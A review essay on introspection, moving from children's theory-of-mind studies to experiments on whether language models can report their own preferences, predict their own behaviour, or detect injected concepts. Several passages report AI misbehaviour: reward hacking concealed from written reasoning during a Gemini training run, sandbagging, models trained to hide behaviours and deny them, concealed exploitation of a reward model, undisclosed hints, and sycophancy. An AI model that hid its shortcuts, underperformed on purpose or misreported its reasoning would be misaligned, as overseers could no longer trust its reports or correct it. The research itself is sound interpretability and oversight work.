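The differences are modest on a scale from −4 to 4, but the experience changed the children's behaviour in both directions. The children can't have been matching what they saw to their own appearance, because a blindfolded child sees darkness, not a covered face. *Do 18-month old humans have a theory of mind?* (Bownds, 2011) describes a follow-up in which Senju and colleagues had 18-month-olds wear either an opaque or a trick blindfold. The children then watched an actor in the same kind of blindfold while a puppet took away an object. Only those who had worn the opaque kind expected the actor to act on a false belief about where the object was.

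The children may not have needed introspection for this. Meltzoff and Brooks offer three accounts of what they learned. The children may have noticed that their own seeing stopped and attributed the same inner experience to the adult. They may have learned that the cloth is opaque. Or they may have learned how a viewer, a barrier and an object must be arranged for the viewer to see the object, which applies equally to oneself and others. Meltzoff and Brooks think this last account has special merit.

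Only the first account requires the children to attend to their own experience as such. On the other two, a child need only notice that the toy disappears when the cloth goes up. This is much like Gordon's ascent routine, in which a person answers a question about a mind by looking at the world. *A Bayesian Developmental Approach to Robotic Goal-Based Imitation Learning* models the blindfold results similarly, by adding a yes-or-no variable for the blindfold to a probabilistic model of looking. Meltzoff and Brooks also think children might learn the same thing without any experience of their own, by watching a blindfolded adult fumble for objects or pick them up easily.

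Meltzoff and Brooks describe an experiment with even younger babies that comes closer to intent because it deals with goals. Jessica Sommerville and colleagues gave three-month-olds, who are too young to grasp things well, Velcro-covered mittens that toys stuck to. The babies then watched an adult's mittened hand reach for one of two toys. Once the babies lost interest, the researchers swapped the toys' positions. Babies who had used the mittens looked longer when the hand reached for the new toy than when it reached to a new place for the old one, as though they had expected the adult to want the same toy. Babies who had not used the mittens showed no consistent pattern.

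Szilvia Biro and Alan Leslie objected that babies using the mittens also see a hand picking up toys, and that seeing this might be enough. They showed babies a rod with a Velcro tip lifting toys and got much the same result. In *Learning from their own actions*, Gerson and Woodward (2013) compared 30 three-month-olds who used the mittens with 30 who only watched, and found that using the mittens had a benefit that watching did not. But the benefit did not carry over to a new context, at least after such brief training.

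If Gerson and Woodward are right, babies learn something about goals by acting that they cannot learn just by watching. But they may learn it without examining their own intentions. Reaching for toys may improve the system that plans their own reaches, and they may use the same system to understand someone else's. They would then infer another person's goal from their own case through a process they cannot describe.

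### Judging oneself and judging others

Carruthers has a general argument against Goldman's view that people read others by introspecting a simulated state and then attributing it to someone else. If that view is right, damage to the attribution step should produce a person who knows his own mind but cannot read other people's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carruthers argued in 2009 that nobody has found such a person. Nor has anyone found a species that can introspect but cannot represent the minds of others, as one would expect if introspection had evolved first.

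Carruthers's explanation is that one faculty interprets both oneself and other people. If so, introspection cannot be a precondition for mindreading, because knowing one's own mind is itself a form of mindreading. The missing cases are no problem for Gordon, who gives introspection no role in reading others. Goldman's defenders need to find someone who is good at reading their own mind but bad at reading other people's, or the reverse. Evidence that people who are bad at one tend to be bad at the other does not help them, because Carruthers predicts that too.

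Autistic people often do poorly on tests of mindreading. To see how well they know their own minds, researchers usually measure metacognition, the ability to judge one's own performance. Someone with good metacognition is more confident when she is right than when she is wrong. *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* reports that autistic people's confidence was a less accurate guide to their performance than other people's. Autism might cause both problems by damaging two separate systems, which the paper calls a "double hit". To rule this out, the researchers had non-autistic people judge their own performance while also doing a second task. *The future of metacognition research* reports that their confidence became less accurate when the second task involved mindreading, but not when it was an equally demanding task without mindreading. The two abilities therefore seem to draw on the same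 resources.

Other studies have found cases that might count against Carruthers. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, had people bet on whether their answers were right. Among both students and the general public, people with more autistic traits bet less accurately. But adults with a diagnosis of autism were as accurate as a comparison group of the same age and IQ, though they took longer. They may have reached the same answers by a slower route, in which case their metacognition was not fully intact. In *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations*, autistic people were worse than others at rotating shapes in their heads but better at judging how well they had done. The paper attributes the conflicting results partly to differences in how researchers define their autistic samples. Neither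 finding gives Goldman the case he needs unless the same individuals are also clearly poor at reading others.

Two recent brain-stimulation studies suggest that metacognition and mindreading are separate abilities. In *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, a weak current changed how confident people were but not how well they took another person's perspective. The two abilities were also not significantly correlated without stimulation. *Frontopolar Cortex Interacts With Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex to Causally Guide Metacognition* likewise found no effect of stimulation on mindreading, and little overlap between the brain networks for the two abilities. The paper acknowledges that the lack of overlap does not by itself refute the view that metacognition is mindreading directed at oneself.

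These results fit poorly with Carruthers's view, but they give little support to Goldman's. If people had to read their own states to read other people's, those who were better at one should generally be better at the other.

The evidence from children is also divided. *Are children's judgments of another's accuracy linked to their metacognitive confidence judgments?* cites a study in which children who better understood false beliefs at three knew more about how to memorise things at five. In another, 18-month-olds who persisted with impossible tasks were more willing to learn a word from an unreliable teacher. But preschoolers who were good at skipping questions when unsure were no better at understanding false beliefs, and a later study found the same in Germany and Japan. Keleş Ertürk and Tepeli (2024), in *The Effect of Social Information Processing, Self-Regulation and Metacognition*,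 tested 310 children aged three to five and concluded that the ability to process social information improves mindreading partly through metacognition. But they assumed this causal order in their statistical model, and correlations alone cannot confirm it.

Metacognition is also a narrow stand-in for introspection. Someone can judge well whether she rotated a shape correctly and still not know why she took £50 today instead of £60 next month. The tests measure whether people know how likely they are to be right, but inferring intent from one's own case requires knowing what one would have been trying to do.

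## Can language models describe how they decide?

A language model that judged people by a description of itself would need that description to be accurate. The description would have to cover which features of the options affect the model's choices, how much each one counts, and how the model combines them. Researchers can test such descriptions more strictly in models than in people, because they can give a model new preferences and repeat a question without the model remembering its last answer. For example, they can have the same model assess a job applicant with and without the spilled coffee, whereas a person would remember the first assessment.

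### Reporting random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini (both 2024) much the same test that people had taken with imaginary homes. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of choice, such as Macbeth choosing a flat or Thor a refrigerator. The two options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for a flat. Each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. He chose whichever flat had the higher weighted total.

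The researchers then fine-tuned both models, training them further on a narrower set of examples. The examples showed 50 choices by each character but never mentioned a weight. Each model then made 50 new choices on behalf of each character, and the researchers estimated from these which weights it was using. They asked it in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute, so that it could not infer the answer from its choices. The table shows how well the weights each model stated correlated with those estimated from its choices.

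| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| By the original model, which had never seen the characters' choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After fine-tuning on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice in reporting other characters' weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| On new characters with no trained preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| On new characters with no trained preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

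A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. The reports are far from exact, but common sense cannot explain their accuracy, because the weights were random and the original models, which had only common sense to go on, did little better than chance. Nisbett and Wilson's account of human reports as guesses based on shared beliefs therefore does not fit the models' reports.

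To give the models practice, Plunkett and colleagues showed them the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. Practice also helped with characters whose preferences the models had not been trained on, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. Common sense could explain why the reports about these characters were fairly accurate before the practice. If a model assumes that Valjean would want a cheap cereal, that assumption will shape both its choices for him and its report. Practice more than doubled the share of variation that the reports explained, though some of the gain could come from learning how to use a scale from −100 to 100.

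These correlations would still be 1 if a model's only error were to overstate every weight by half. But that mistake amounts to misjudging how noisy its choices are, and Skalse and Abate found that this is harmless for an observer who assumes noisy rationality.

With practice, the models came close to the 0.80 that people reached when choosing homes. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the human figure is an average over individuals and people had no practice in reporting. The test also did not ask the models how they combined the attributes, which was the hardest part for people. More than half of the human participants were wrong about their method of choosing, whereas the models had learned from characters who all used a weighted total. The models were also choosing as characters such as Macbeth, not for themselves, so their reports may only reflect what they had learned about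 a character from his choices.

### Stored facts or a view of the process?

Plunkett and colleagues themselves raise the objection that training a model to choose high ceilings for Macbeth may also have given it a separate disposition to say that ceilings matter to him. The report would then be correct without depending on how the model makes its decisions, and it might stay the same even if those decisions later changed.

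A year later, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the source of such reports inside the network. They repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of open-weight models, whose internal workings anyone can inspect, and saved copies of the largest one during training. The model learned to choose by the characters' preferences long before it could state them. In an early copy, the weights it used to choose correlated at 0.82 with the characters' true weights, but its reports correlated at about 0.25 with the weights it used. In a later copy, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The reports improved even though the researchers had not trained the model to report anything.

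Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the new preferences. Two of them reported preferences somewhat opposite to their choices, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain. So learning to choose well does not automatically teach a model to report its preferences accurately, and how well it chooses does not show whether its reports are accurate.

The early and late copies seem to differ in where the network stores the preference. A language model processes text in a series of layers, 64 in this case, and the preferences moved to earlier layers during training. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a preference has to be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use it. To test this, they took a 40-layer model that could not report its weights and trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Its reports became much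 more accurate.

They then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. In each pair, one model started from the early copy and the other from the late copy. Both chose well, but only the model that started from the late copy reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each component of the new training contributed to choosing and to reporting, and compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means the same components matter in the same proportions. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. In the accurate group, the components that mattered most for both tasks were typically in layer 38. In the inaccurate group, reporting also relied mainly on layer 38, but choosing relied mainly on layer 49.

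As a further check, they switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task came back. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same amount.

This is good evidence that an accurate report and the choice it describes can share a cause, which weakens the objection. It does not refute the objection for any particular model, because the two groups overlapped. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a model with an accurate report and a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator". A report can also share a cause with a choice without the model observing how it made the choice. For example, the model may store the single fact that Macbeth loves high ceilings and use it both to choose for him and to describe him. An observer reasoning from its own case could rely on such a report,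 because the report would change with the preference. But it would miss influences on choices that aren't preferences, such as a tendency to pick whichever option comes first.

Models can also describe their broader tendencies. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples that showed a tendency, such as taking risks, but never named it. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the models could describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse with significant accuracy. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code produced the statement "The code I write is insecure".

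Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest a simpler explanation for the last result. The text models first learn from may already link insecure code with people's remarks about it, so training a model to write insecure code may also make it more likely to produce those remarks. The same could be true of gambling and statements about loving risk. This explanation is less likely for Macbeth's weights, because no existing text links his choice of flat with a random list of five numbers.

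### Predicting oneself better than others can

To simulate other people, one needs to know what one would do, but not why. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models have privileged access to their own behaviour. By their definition, a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. Nisbett and Wilson had set a similar standard for people when they asked whether participants knew more than observers.

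Binder and colleagues asked models hypothetical questions, such as whether their answer to a certain prompt would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They checked the models' predictions by giving them the prompt itself in a separate conversation. They fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new types of prompt.

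| Model whose behaviour was the target | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage does not depend on one model being more capable. More data did not remove the advantage either, as GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. But the ability appeared only after training. Before that, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

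In another experiment, the researchers took a version of GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers from another company's model. This changed how it answered other prompts too. They gave it no new examples of self-prediction. Yet where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If it had relied on stored facts about itself, those facts would have been out of date.

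Binder and colleagues think the models may predict themselves by self-simulation. If a model is asked for the second letter of the answer it would give to the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", the network might first work out internally that it would continue with "Fuji" and then extract the "u". This is how a simulator predicts someone else, except that the model applies the method to itself. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this without being able to report anything about the operations that produced the answer. Goldman's introspective mechanism has the same limit.

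To infer B's value, the impatient onlooker needed to estimate how often he would take A, and self-simulation could still give him that estimate. Models trained to predict themselves were fairly good at estimating such frequencies. For example, if a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%, the second letter of its answer is "a" 70% of the time. In a test like this, Llama's estimates were off by an average of 23.0 points before training and 8.7 afterwards. A model trained on Llama's behaviour was off by 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so the models did not learn the frequencies from them.

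But models could not predict the tone of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story, or the length of a reply. This fits the idea that models predict their own behavior by simulating it, since a network cannot run through a whole story before producing its first word. Self-prediction would be most useful for these longer tasks, because most human actions that call for an explanation are more like writing a story than producing a single word.

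Models also had no advantage in predicting one of their own biases. Many models show sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user, by changing a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?" Llama correctly predicted whether it would do this 74.5% of the time, but GPT-4o, with the same data, predicted Llama's behaviour slightly better, at 76.5%. An observer most needs to know about biases like this one when separating what someone wants from how they pursue it.

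### Is a model its own best predictor?

Song and colleagues dispute that a model shows privileged access when it predicts its own behaviour better than another model does. GPT-4o and Llama differ in their design and training, so each may have trouble learning to predict the other for reasons unrelated to introspection. A better comparison would be with a nearly identical model. If a model predicts itself no better than the nearly identical one does, its advantage over less similar models comes from similarity.

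They tested 21 open-weight models without any fine-tuning, including some that differed only in the random numbers with which their training began. In one experiment, the models compared pairs of sentences that differed in a small way that made one of them ungrammatical. A model's implicit preference is

Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

where P is the probability that it would produce the sentence. The researchers compared this with the model's answers to questions such as which of the two was the better English sentence. In a second experiment, models judged which of two words was the better continuation of a text.

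Asking the models about grammar and measuring their probabilities both gave mostly correct answers, but the two methods agreed only weakly. Where the models disagreed about the grammar, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. This correlation was no higher than similarity alone would predict, since a model's answers matched the probabilities of very similar models about as well as they matched its own. In models with more than 70 billion parameters, the answers were more accurate than the probabilities, which suggests that what these models state about language is a separate body of knowledge.

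Song and colleagues may have tested something slightly different from introspection. A model can judge which continuation is better without considering which one it would write, just as a person can recognise good grammar without using it. But some of their texts were random strings of words with no correct answer, so a model had little to go on except its own inclinations, and they found no advantage there either.

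The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Binder and colleagues also found little self-knowledge before training, and Song and colleagues did not test models that had trained on their own behaviour. The criticism about similarity applies to the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o, but not to the experiment in which GPT-4o's behaviour changed, because that experiment compared the model only with its earlier version. The criticism is also compatible with a practical kind of self-knowledge, because if two nearly identical models can predict each other as well as themselves, one model's answers about itself are equally good evidence about the other.

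### Reasons that models leave out

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer. When a model works through a long calculation this way, it uses what it has written, so the text is part of how it reaches the answer. As an account of the decision, though, the text can leave out other influences, just as a shopper explaining a choice of stockings leaves out their position.

Researchers test for omissions by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B, and checking whether the model switches to B. If it does, the hint made the difference, and an honest account should mention it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models disclosed that they had used a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 evaluation of 12 open-weight models whose written reasoning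 was faithful between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. In one study, training that rewards only correct answers, now a standard way to improve reasoning, made the reasoning 10–14 points less faithful without making the answers less accurate.

Whether a model mentions a hint may depend more on how the hint looks than on whether it affected the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1, when given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. People likewise overlook causes that seem too trivial to matter.

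These experiments test whether models volunteer their reasons, which, as Plunkett and colleagues note, is different from whether they could give them when asked. But models can be wrong even when asked. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from text in which people explain addition, so in effect it made a theory-based inference about itself using a theory about people.

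Training can also widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. In October 2026, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) described a small training run in which pressure against reward hacking also fell on the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In a passage that Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes, the company gives these figures:

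| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest hacking | rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model therefore wrote about shortcuts much less while apparently taking them more often. If the features of the solutions fairly indicate how often it hacked, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the drop. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

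A model with this training would underestimate how often other agents take shortcuts under pressure to score well if it based its predictions on its written account of itself. It might avoid this mistake by simulating the other agents instead.

### Training models to explain themselves

Other researchers train models directly to describe their own behaviour, rewarding reports that match what the researchers have already established. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Belinda Li and colleagues finding that a model needs much less data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model. Ferrara (2026) found in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that eight open-weight models could not tell whether someone had altered their internal computation, but a model fine-tuned to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

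Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, wanted a method that would work for behaviours nobody had thought to train for. They made hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B and gave each a known behaviour. For example, one copy always chose the cheapest home, and another added spelling mistakes when a user asked it to correct them. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they could attach to any copy, so that each copy described its own behaviour when asked. A second round of training favoured accurate descriptions over plausible but false ones.

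Researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, that were trained to deny what they do. Given ten guesses per model, an AI investigator that could question a model through the adapter identified its behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that examines a model's internal workings. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

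The adapter also worked, though less reliably, on models further from its training. Nine models had learned to answer harmful requests written in code. The adapter revealed this at least once for seven of them, but never mentioned the code.

Models seem to hold usable information about their own behaviour before an adapter is added, though ordinary questions may not bring it out. In tests on Qwen3 models, even a fixed adjustment to the activity of a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions. Larger models benefited more, with the rate under an adapter rising from 37.7% for the smallest model to 77.3% for one with 14 billion parameters. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that the adapter produces introspection in Binder's sense, which would require a comparison with an outside model.

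The adapter's main weakness is that it tends to produce false reports when a model has none of the behaviours covered in the adapter's training, describing one of them anyway. In one test, two models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. With the adapter, they reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their responses, while models that were not sandbagging did so in 15.8%. If half of all models sandbagged, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model does so from 50% to 68%, and if only one in twenty did, the probability would rise from 5% to 10%.

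The most telling failure for inferring intent involves a model trained to exploit flaws in a reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. The training gave it 52 separate behaviours. The model disclosed 2 of them on its own and 16 with the adapter, but it never disclosed their shared purpose, which was to get high scores. Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter to describe one behaviour per model, so a different training set might give better results.

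An agent with this kind of self-knowledge could report what it tends to do without reporting its purpose in doing it. It could infer the worker's intent no better than the onlooker who knows only that he too would have taken the £50.

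## Do language models' self-reports come from access to their internal states?

A self-report that an outsider could produce from public evidence adds nothing that comes specifically from one's own case. Suppose someone asks a language model why it would take £50 today instead of £60 in a month, and it answers that it would need the cash. Another model that had read only the question might give the same answer, because plenty of text explains why people take money early. Even if the answer is true, anyone who used it to interpret a worker who made the same choice would be relying on general beliefs about people, which they could have consulted directly.

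### Guessing one's own temperature

A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. Iulia Comsa and Murray Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes how Siyuan Song, Harvey Lederman and others challenged this result. Song and colleagues found that a model asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting, while a model asked for a "factual" one generally reported a low temperature. A different model shown the same prompt and sentence could also guess the temperature, at least as accurately as the model that had written the sentence.

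Similarly, a person might reread her own angry email and conclude that she must have been tired when she wrote it, but anyone else who read it could conclude the same. The dispute is partly about definitions, since a model's temperature does affect the sentence it writes and so, indirectly, its report. Song and Lederman's group hold that this causal link is not enough for introspection, which they think requires an advantage over outsiders.

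### Putting a thought into the network

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested reports about a state that the text does not reveal. Each layer of a network represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, altered these numbers in the company's Claude models by a method called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. What remains is a pattern for bread.
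2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the pattern to the activations at one layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × pattern for bread

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before using the word for that concept. Without the last requirement, a model could start talking about an injected concept such as bread, read its own words, and infer from them that a thought had been injected.

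Claude Opus 4.1, the newest model in the study, succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The injections did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain the result. Lindsey also considered whether the pattern made the model more likely to mention bread, with claiming to detect a thought being the easiest way to do so. He told the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

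The objection that a model may have learned its reports about Macbeth separately from his preferences is weaker for injected thoughts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains that a pattern for bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injected thought. The model is therefore unlikely to have already learned a report to go with that pattern.

Lindsey is cautious about these results. The ability is highly unreliable, and the models usually fail. With weak injections the model usually detected nothing, and with strong ones it began to produce nonsense. Sometimes it denied detecting anything but the concept still influenced its answer, as when it added that the ocean remained calm. When he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it was aware of the injection. The mechanism may be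 shallow and narrow, and models do not encounter injected patterns in normal use. Lindsey also warns that a model may correctly name the concept but invent other details, such as that a thought felt "overly intense".

### Did the model mean to say it?

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more closely on intent. He asked a model to read a sentence and say the first word that came to mind, but replaced its answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say this, it usually called the word an accident. But if he had injected the pattern for bread while the model was reading the sentence, it was more likely to accept the word as its own. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the bread pattern after the answer, did not have this effect.

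Whether the model claimed the word as its own therefore depended partly on its activations before the word appeared, which nobody could have learned from the conversation. But when Claude Opus 4.1 accepted a planted word, it also made up a reason for having thought of it, much as people explained why they had chosen a photograph they had in fact rejected.

The "intention" here was only a tendency to produce a certain word, which is very different from a purpose such as paying the rent that might guide many different actions. The effect was also strongest at a different layer from the one where injected thoughts were easiest to detect, so Lindsey thinks models use several mechanisms for such tasks. A model that can tell whether it meant to say "bread" may therefore be unable to tell what it was trying to achieve by an action.

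### Noticing without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models. The models often detected an injection but could not identify the concept. The table gives the rate for each measure at its best layer.

| Measure | Qwen3 235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injected thought | 53.9% | 31.7% |
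| Named the right concept | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| Reported a thought when there was none | 0 of 30 trials | 0 of 50 trials |
| Share of wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, pleasant, concrete things. If they had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the mechanism is content-agnostic, meaning it detects that something unusual has happened but not what.

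They suggest that when a model does name the right concept, it does so because the injection makes the word more likely. In Qwen, wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while right ones came 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. When the injection stopped before the model began to answer, the model detected it about as often, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. These results also cast doubt on how much of Claude's 20% came from identifying the thought, because Lindsey kept injecting the pattern while Claude answered.

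Qwen's reports of injections came partly from a bias towards saying yes. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore also looked at settings where it distinguished the two. In one of these, it still agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Because it reported injections in itself more often than it agreed with either of these claims, they think some of the detection is real, and they still call it introspection.

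*Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found more sensitivity to content in a smaller Qwen model. By default, the model denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation, although its middle layers showed signs of detecting one. After it received a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts the researchers had used also rose, from 0.61 to 1.05 bits; perfect identification would be about 3.2 bits. Lederman and Mahowald reply that this information may show only that the injected word had become more probable, not that the model recognised it as injected.

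Inferring intent depends more on access to the content of an internal state than on detecting that the state is there. An onlooker who sensed only that something had pushed him towards the £50 would still have to guess what that was.

### Two conditions for introspection

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that a test of introspection must establish both privileged access and second-order computation. It defines privileged access as a report's dependence on internal states beyond what the input reveals. Second-order computation means that the report comes from a representation of the model's own state as a state. Every step in a network uses its activations, but a model that classifies a film review as positive is representing the review, not its own processing. Similarly, a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded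 a threshold could give reliable reports without any representation of what an activation is.

An experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues has been used to test whether language models have privileged access to their internal states. The researchers recorded a model's activations as it processed sentences about good and bad behaviour, sorted the sentences into two groups by those activations, and labelled each group. The model then saw some labelled sentences and predicted the labels of others. It did well, which seemed to show that it could monitor its own activity.

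Singh and colleagues applied two controls:

- They trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the words before the network has processed them. These classifiers predicted labels based on the main pattern in the model's activity as well as the model did, or better.
- They shuffled the moral labels that had been used to find a pattern in the activations. The new pattern was still a real feature of the model's activity, but it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the commoner label.

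The same objection applies to a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false information that conflicted with what they had learned, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly each answer appeared in a model's activations, sorted the strengths into three levels, and had the model predict the level. Llama 3 70B predicted the false answer's level correctly 54% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 42% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 55% and 50%.

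These controls show only that the models could have succeeded without privileged access. In the experiment with false information, for example, the classifiers learned from 450 cases, while the models saw only 30. A model may also have access to meaningful patterns in its activity but not to the arbitrary ones that shuffling produces. Still, a positive result is not evidence of privileged access if the words alone are enough to predict the same labels.

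### Mistaking a prompt for an injection

Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access by design, since the text is the same with or without it. Singh and colleagues tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. In added trials, they left the activations unchanged but began the prompt with a long series of lines such as "You are obsessed with" a certain concept. When the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, they often called these trials injections. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection for 48.5% of the altered prompts but only 10.9% of real injections.

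That mistake is understandable, because the prompt had imposed a thought on the model and the test offered no better answer. A fairer test also let the models answer that someone had altered the prompt. The table shows the distribution of Llama 3.1 70B's answers under one wording of this test.

| What the researchers did | Answered "nothing" | Answered "injected thought" | Answered "altered prompt" |
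|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a thought | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama mistook an injected thought for an altered prompt almost as often as it identified it correctly. Singh and colleagues conclude that its answers may reflect a general sensitivity to irregularity. Still, if the three kinds of trial are equally common, its reports of an injected thought are right 58% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Under the other wording, Llama's answers were near chance.

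The bottom row also suggests that Llama was bad at the task for reasons unrelated to introspection. It answered "nothing" for more than half of the altered prompts, even though it could read the lines about the obsession. A model that overlooks such public evidence may also fail to use private evidence.

Singh and colleagues do not claim that models lack introspection. They could not test Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations only Anthropic can alter, and they accept that a model could monitor its own states without knowing where they came from. They also note that a model could pass their test by learning the signs of an injection, without representing its own states as such. Another group trained a Qwen model to detect injections 95.5% of the time with no false alarms, but the training may have taught it a trick specific to that task.

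### Changing a state on request

If a model has access to its internal states, it might also be able to control them. In human neurofeedback, people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score computed from it. Ji-An's group adapted this for language models and reported that models could shift their activations towards a target. But the models could work out the target from the examples. A model that saw kind sentences with one label and cruel sentences with another could shift its activations just by writing, or planning to write, something kind.

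Aoki and colleagues removed this clue. They had each model repeat the same sentence 50 times and gave the model a score from 0 to 100 after each repetition. They calculated the score from the model's activations, using it to measure, for example, how positive the sentence seemed to the model, but they told the model only to try to raise the score. To succeed, the model would have to find out which internal changes raised it.

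Rewarding one direction rather than its opposite made a statistically significant difference, with the expected sign, in 45 of 120 combinations of model, dataset, layer and measure. That is far more than chance would produce, but the effects were all small, and more than half came from the data on positive and negative sentences. With that data, activity at the middle layer became more positive over time even when the scores were random.

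Failure on this task is weak evidence against introspection. A model might be able to report a state that it cannot change, and repeating a fixed sentence may give it little opportunity to change anything. Lindsey found that Claude models could represent aquariums more strongly while copying an unrelated sentence if he told them to think about aquariums. But he named the target in the instruction, so following it does not require privileged access.

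### Which reports survive the controls?

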